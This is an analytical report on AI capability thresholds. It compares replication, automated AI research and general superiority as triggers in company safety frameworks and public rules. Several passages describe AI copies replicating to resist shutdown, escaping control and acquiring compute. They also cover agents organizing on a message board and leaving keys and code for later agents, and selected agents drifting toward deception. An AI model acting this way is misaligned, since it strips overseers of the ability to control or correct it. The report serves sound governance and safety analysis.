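The combination of superiority and replication is the most dangerous, and a system that has either one might gain the other. Large numbers could make up for limited individual ability. If 100,000 copies of a human-level system each worked ten times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do as many hours' worth of work as 4.2 million full-time employees. Together they might outperform most human organizations, even if no copy were superior to a skilled person.

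Extra workers help much more with some problems than with others. A thousand people can search a thousand buildings for a fault faster than one genius can, but a thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster. Copies of one model also have the same weaknesses, so they may all miss the same mistake.

They would also need a lot of hardware. If each copy ran on a single data-center chip that cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 copies would cost about $0.9 to $1.8 billion a year. Escaped agents would struggle to pay or steal that much without anyone noticing, while a large AI company already spends more. Large numbers of human-level agents are therefore more likely to achieve collective superiority inside a company than after escaping, at least until much cheaper chips can run capable models.

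A superior system would almost certainly have the software skills to replicate, and it would often have a reason to, since copies would help protect it against shutdown. A lack of access or suitable hardware might stop it. If a model needed much of a data center to run, it could run in few places, and its developer could watch those places closely. Whether a superior system replicated would then depend on its choices and on how well people confined it.

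A superior AI would normally be able to replicate, but a replicating AI would become superior only if its copies improved, evolved or worked together in great numbers. Even then, the copies might not act as one. If they varied and competed for chips, selection would favour those that spread best, and some might gain by betraying others to people. Copies that all kept exactly the same goal would have less reason to fight, but selection would also have little variation to act on.

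## Which thresholds have developers and governments adopted?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made automated AI research a central threshold in their safety rules. All three once had a separate threshold for replication, but none does now, even though models have become far better at it. Governments and scientists have named unapproved replication as a danger in several public texts. Hardly anyone has adopted general intelligence as the threshold, apart from those who want to prohibit superintelligence.

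### What the companies require

Each company has a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions that should follow if a model gains them. None of the three frameworks makes AGI a trigger for safeguards. The companies mostly use general capability to decide which models need testing. Google DeepMind, for example, considers general benchmark results when deciding whether to retest a modified model for dangerous abilities.

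The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns AI that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that its sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, and it fits Hubinger's scenario of a model that corrupts its own company's safety research.

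The remaining threshold is automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed in either of these cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in pace, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

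Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI must actually speed up progress. If the pace would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them, the threshold isn't crossed, even though the pace is double what it would have been.

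OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

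Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. For the second, it recommends stricter protection of the model's weights, at RAND's security level 4 out of 5, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

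| Company | Speed-up that counts | Automation that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace | All its research scientists and engineers | More security work, monitoring and outside review; a pause only in some circumstances |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A superhuman research scientist | No further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
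| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Any Google team working on AI capabilities | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

Because of these differences, the same rate of progress could meet one developer's threshold but not another's. METR's best estimate in October was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is right at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be below or above Anthropic's threshold. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's baseline is a period without significant AI help, while AI may already have contributed to the progress that METR used as its baseline.

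Anthropic sets a lower threshold than OpenAI but makes a weaker commitment to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It gave up that general promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay as needed if it has a model that meets the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but that condition is unlikely to hold in a close race.

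### How replication lost its place

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for "ASL-3", a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy turned this trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but wouldn't automatically have to adopt them. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models' ability to do AI research.

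Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard." Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped replication from the set entirely, as Air and colleagues point out, and the July version doesn't restore it.

OpenAI's original framework put replication and self-improvement together in a category called "Model Autonomy". Pan and colleagues report that the framework counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk. In April 2025 OpenAI split the category. Self-improvement became a tracked category, which can block a release, while replication became a "research category", which OpenAI studies but doesn't treat as enough to block a release by itself. This was a demotion for replication, although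 Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the research categories as new additions.

OpenAI did not make replication a tracked category because its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough. It considered self-improvement a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially irreversible, because a rapid rise in capabilities could be hard to follow.

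Google DeepMind made a similar change with less explanation. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists "Autonomy" among the areas covered in May 2024. A model reached the autonomy threshold if it could gain resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The current framework instead has a lower-tier threshold for stealth and awareness of surroundings, which a model reaches when Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google mentions a model stealing its own weights only to say that good security also helps prevent this.

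### Do the reasons still hold?

Since these decisions, some models have gone from rarely replicating themselves in tests to doing so often. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument, because the company never claimed that models would remain unable to copy themselves, only that the ability it had first tested for wasn't dangerous enough to require ASL-3. The 2024 debate about escaped agents partly supports that position, since even participants who thought the agents would be hard to remove often doubted that they could do catastrophic harm.

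Restoring the old trigger would also change little at Anthropic, because the company already applies ASL-3 protections to address the risk of biological and chemical weapons. Those protections include filters on what users can get from a model and controls against the theft of its weights. They could make an escape harder, but they wouldn't help anyone find and delete copies that had already escaped. In its explanation, Anthropic also doesn't specify how far beyond the original level a model's ability to replicate would have to go to be dangerous enough.

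OpenAI's reason for leaving replication out, a lack of development in the field, is weaker than it was. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Since April 2025, researchers have built tests of the whole copying process and a worm that devises its own attacks, so there is now a good case that the risk from replication is plausible, measurable and new. OpenAI can still defend leaving replication out, because nobody has shown that the copies could survive long enough or do enough to cause harm that is severe and impossible to remedy.

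OpenAI also defines the category narrowly. It covers AI that survives, replicates, resists shutdown, gains resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, without using an ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. An agent that spreads by hacking, like those in the Palisade experiment, would therefore mainly fall under cybersecurity. This sensibly avoids counting a danger twice, but a test of whether a model can break into computers doesn't show whether its copies would survive attempts to remove them.

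OpenAI has already acted on the cybersecurity threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, it designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

But OpenAI was changing its rules as Astra reached the threshold. The 2025 framework forbade further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, after concluding that Astra was nearing the threshold. It doesn't appear to have published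 the new version by early December. A company that sets its own threshold can act on it quickly, but it can also decide under pressure what the threshold requires it to do.

### What governments and scientists have named

The best-known red line on replication came from a March 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The scientists declared that AI should be unable to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. They applied the same rule to an AI that builds new systems at least as capable as itself, so the red line covers automated AI research as well as copying.

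The red line covers what AI is *able* to do, which makes it very strict. Several open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests. Researchers had approved those tests, but a model that can copy itself with permission could also do so without it. Read literally, the red line would therefore rule out models that are already in circulation and that nobody can recall. A ban on *deploying* agents to copy themselves without permission would be easier to apply now, but it would protect people less if an agent disobeyed.

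At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a statement that recognized severe risks from AI that is able or inclined to evade human oversight. They listed autonomous replication and adaptation without explicit human approval as one way AI could evade it. The statement wasn't binding and didn't specify how well a model would have to replicate before governments should step in.

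The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models must assess four risks, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication and self-improvement among the possible sources of that risk. But developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, so they must consider self-replication without automatically having to stop when a model becomes capable of it.

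California's SB 53 is even less specific about replication. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades the control of its developer or user, whether or not the model copies itself. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves. A company could therefore drop replication from its list, as long as it disclosed what it tests for instead.

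Both sets of rules use computing power to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while SB 53's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>. These are rough proxies for general capability, and they become less reliable as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year, below SB 53's threshold, and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, below the AI Act's.

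Company frameworks and public rules have influenced each other. GovAI traces parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to the companies' earlier policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets the requirements in California and Europe. The document covers loss of control, which is not one of the three tracked categories in OpenAI's main framework. Regulation can therefore lead a company to address a danger outside its own tracked categories, even if regulators don't define the threshold.

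Supporters of the superiority view have proposed a much stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for the ban in October 2025. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

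This is the clearest use of general superiority as a threshold, but the short statement doesn't explain how to tell when a project is getting too close to it. Developers can't confirm that a model outperforms people at nearly everything until they have built and tested it. So to enforce the ban, governments would have to restrict something earlier, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the automation of AI research.

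### A test for evolvability

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI safety practice. They argue that tests of a model's capability, bias or deception don't detect when a fixed system has turned into a population of lasting, changeable agents that compete to be copied. Whether a system can become such a population depends on everything around the model as well as the model itself.

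Their assessment covers the five properties introduced earlier: making new instances, passing on changes, producing variation, facing selection and access to the outside world. Suppose a company runs 500 sales agents. Every week, a program deletes the 50 that earned the least, copies the 50 that earned the most and has a language model rewrite the copies' instructions. The agents can browse the web and take payments. This system has all five properties, even if the underlying model is far below every company's threshold for automated research.

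People wrote the program, so this is still breeding. But nobody reviews each new version, and the tactics that sell best might include pressure or deception. The company could discover this through an assessment before an agent tried to escape.

Rana and Singh would then tie the release of an agent system to these limits:

- Agents may not rent cloud computing on their own.
- Agents may not deploy themselves without supervision.
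- Each variant carries a digital signature, which shows who approved it, and the developer can revoke that approval.
- Agents run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach.
- An independent system logs their riskier uses of tools.
- The developer plans shutdown tests in advance and checks that agents still accept correction in unfamiliar conditions.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep the lineage records described earlier, including those for merged models and for the reward models used in training. If one agent showed a harmful behavior, investigators could look up which other agents had inherited the same notes or tools.

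Several of these limits would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents organized on a message board. A better sandbox might have kept them away from Hugging Face, and independent logs might have revealed the message board sooner. Revoking the agents' permission to run would have stopped them, but it would not have removed the keys and code they had left for later agents. Lineage records would have to cover such shared material as well as each agent's own files.

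Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers, which is the proposal's main weakness. Almost any modern agent with a memory and a web browser has some of the five properties, and they don't say how much of each is too much. A regulator would need to decide, for example, whether one automatic rewrite a month counts as variation or whether it takes thousands. The limits also depend on cooperation, because someone running an open-weight model on their own computer could ignore the signatures and remove the sandbox.

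### Which threshold can people measure, check and act on in time?

Replication is the easiest of these abilities to measure because the copy either works or doesn't, but a failed test proves much less than a successful one. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models on parts of the copying process, and the models managed only a few of the important steps. Pan and colleagues then got weaker models to complete the whole process, using different software to turn them into agents. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower limit on what a model can do.

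Automated research is much harder to measure. Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) had written that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

The amount of work AI does is easier to count, but it isn't the same as progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its researchers work. That seems to exceed the one assistant per researcher in OpenAI's definition of High, but it doesn't show whether new models are arriving five times as fast.

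Outsiders can also check replication more easily than automated research. Air and colleagues published their experimental setup, so other researchers can repeat the tests on the same open-weight models. Checking automated research requires confidential data on staff, computing power and unreleased models. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that the public can't see. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google's rules for relying on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

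The thresholds also differ in how much time they leave to act. OpenAI's measure of speed requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make what would have been 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before that measure triggered a halt. Its other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if evaluators recognized one. If automated research produced general superiority, that threshold would be reached even later, so it would be the worst of these thresholds for acting in time.

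The developer of a closed model can run a replication test before release, early enough to restrict the model's access. The developer of an open-weight model must have the result before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Even then, somebody might later build better agent software that lets the model pass a test it had failed.

Rana and Singh's limits are the easiest to act on, because they don't depend on knowing exactly how capable a model is. A cloud company could require a person to approve each new server an agent rents, and a developer could stop its agents from launching others without permission. Determined criminals would get around both rules, but the rules would still catch agents that overstepped while doing ordinary work. Neither rule would do much about a superior system that people had willingly put in charge.

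Anthropic removed its replication threshold, which was easy to measure, when the safeguards attached to it came to seem too demanding. The threshold might have lasted longer with milder safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding precautions. The same approach would suit replication. A developer might bar a model that could copy itself from renting servers unsupervised, long before anyone had to decide whether to stop developing it.
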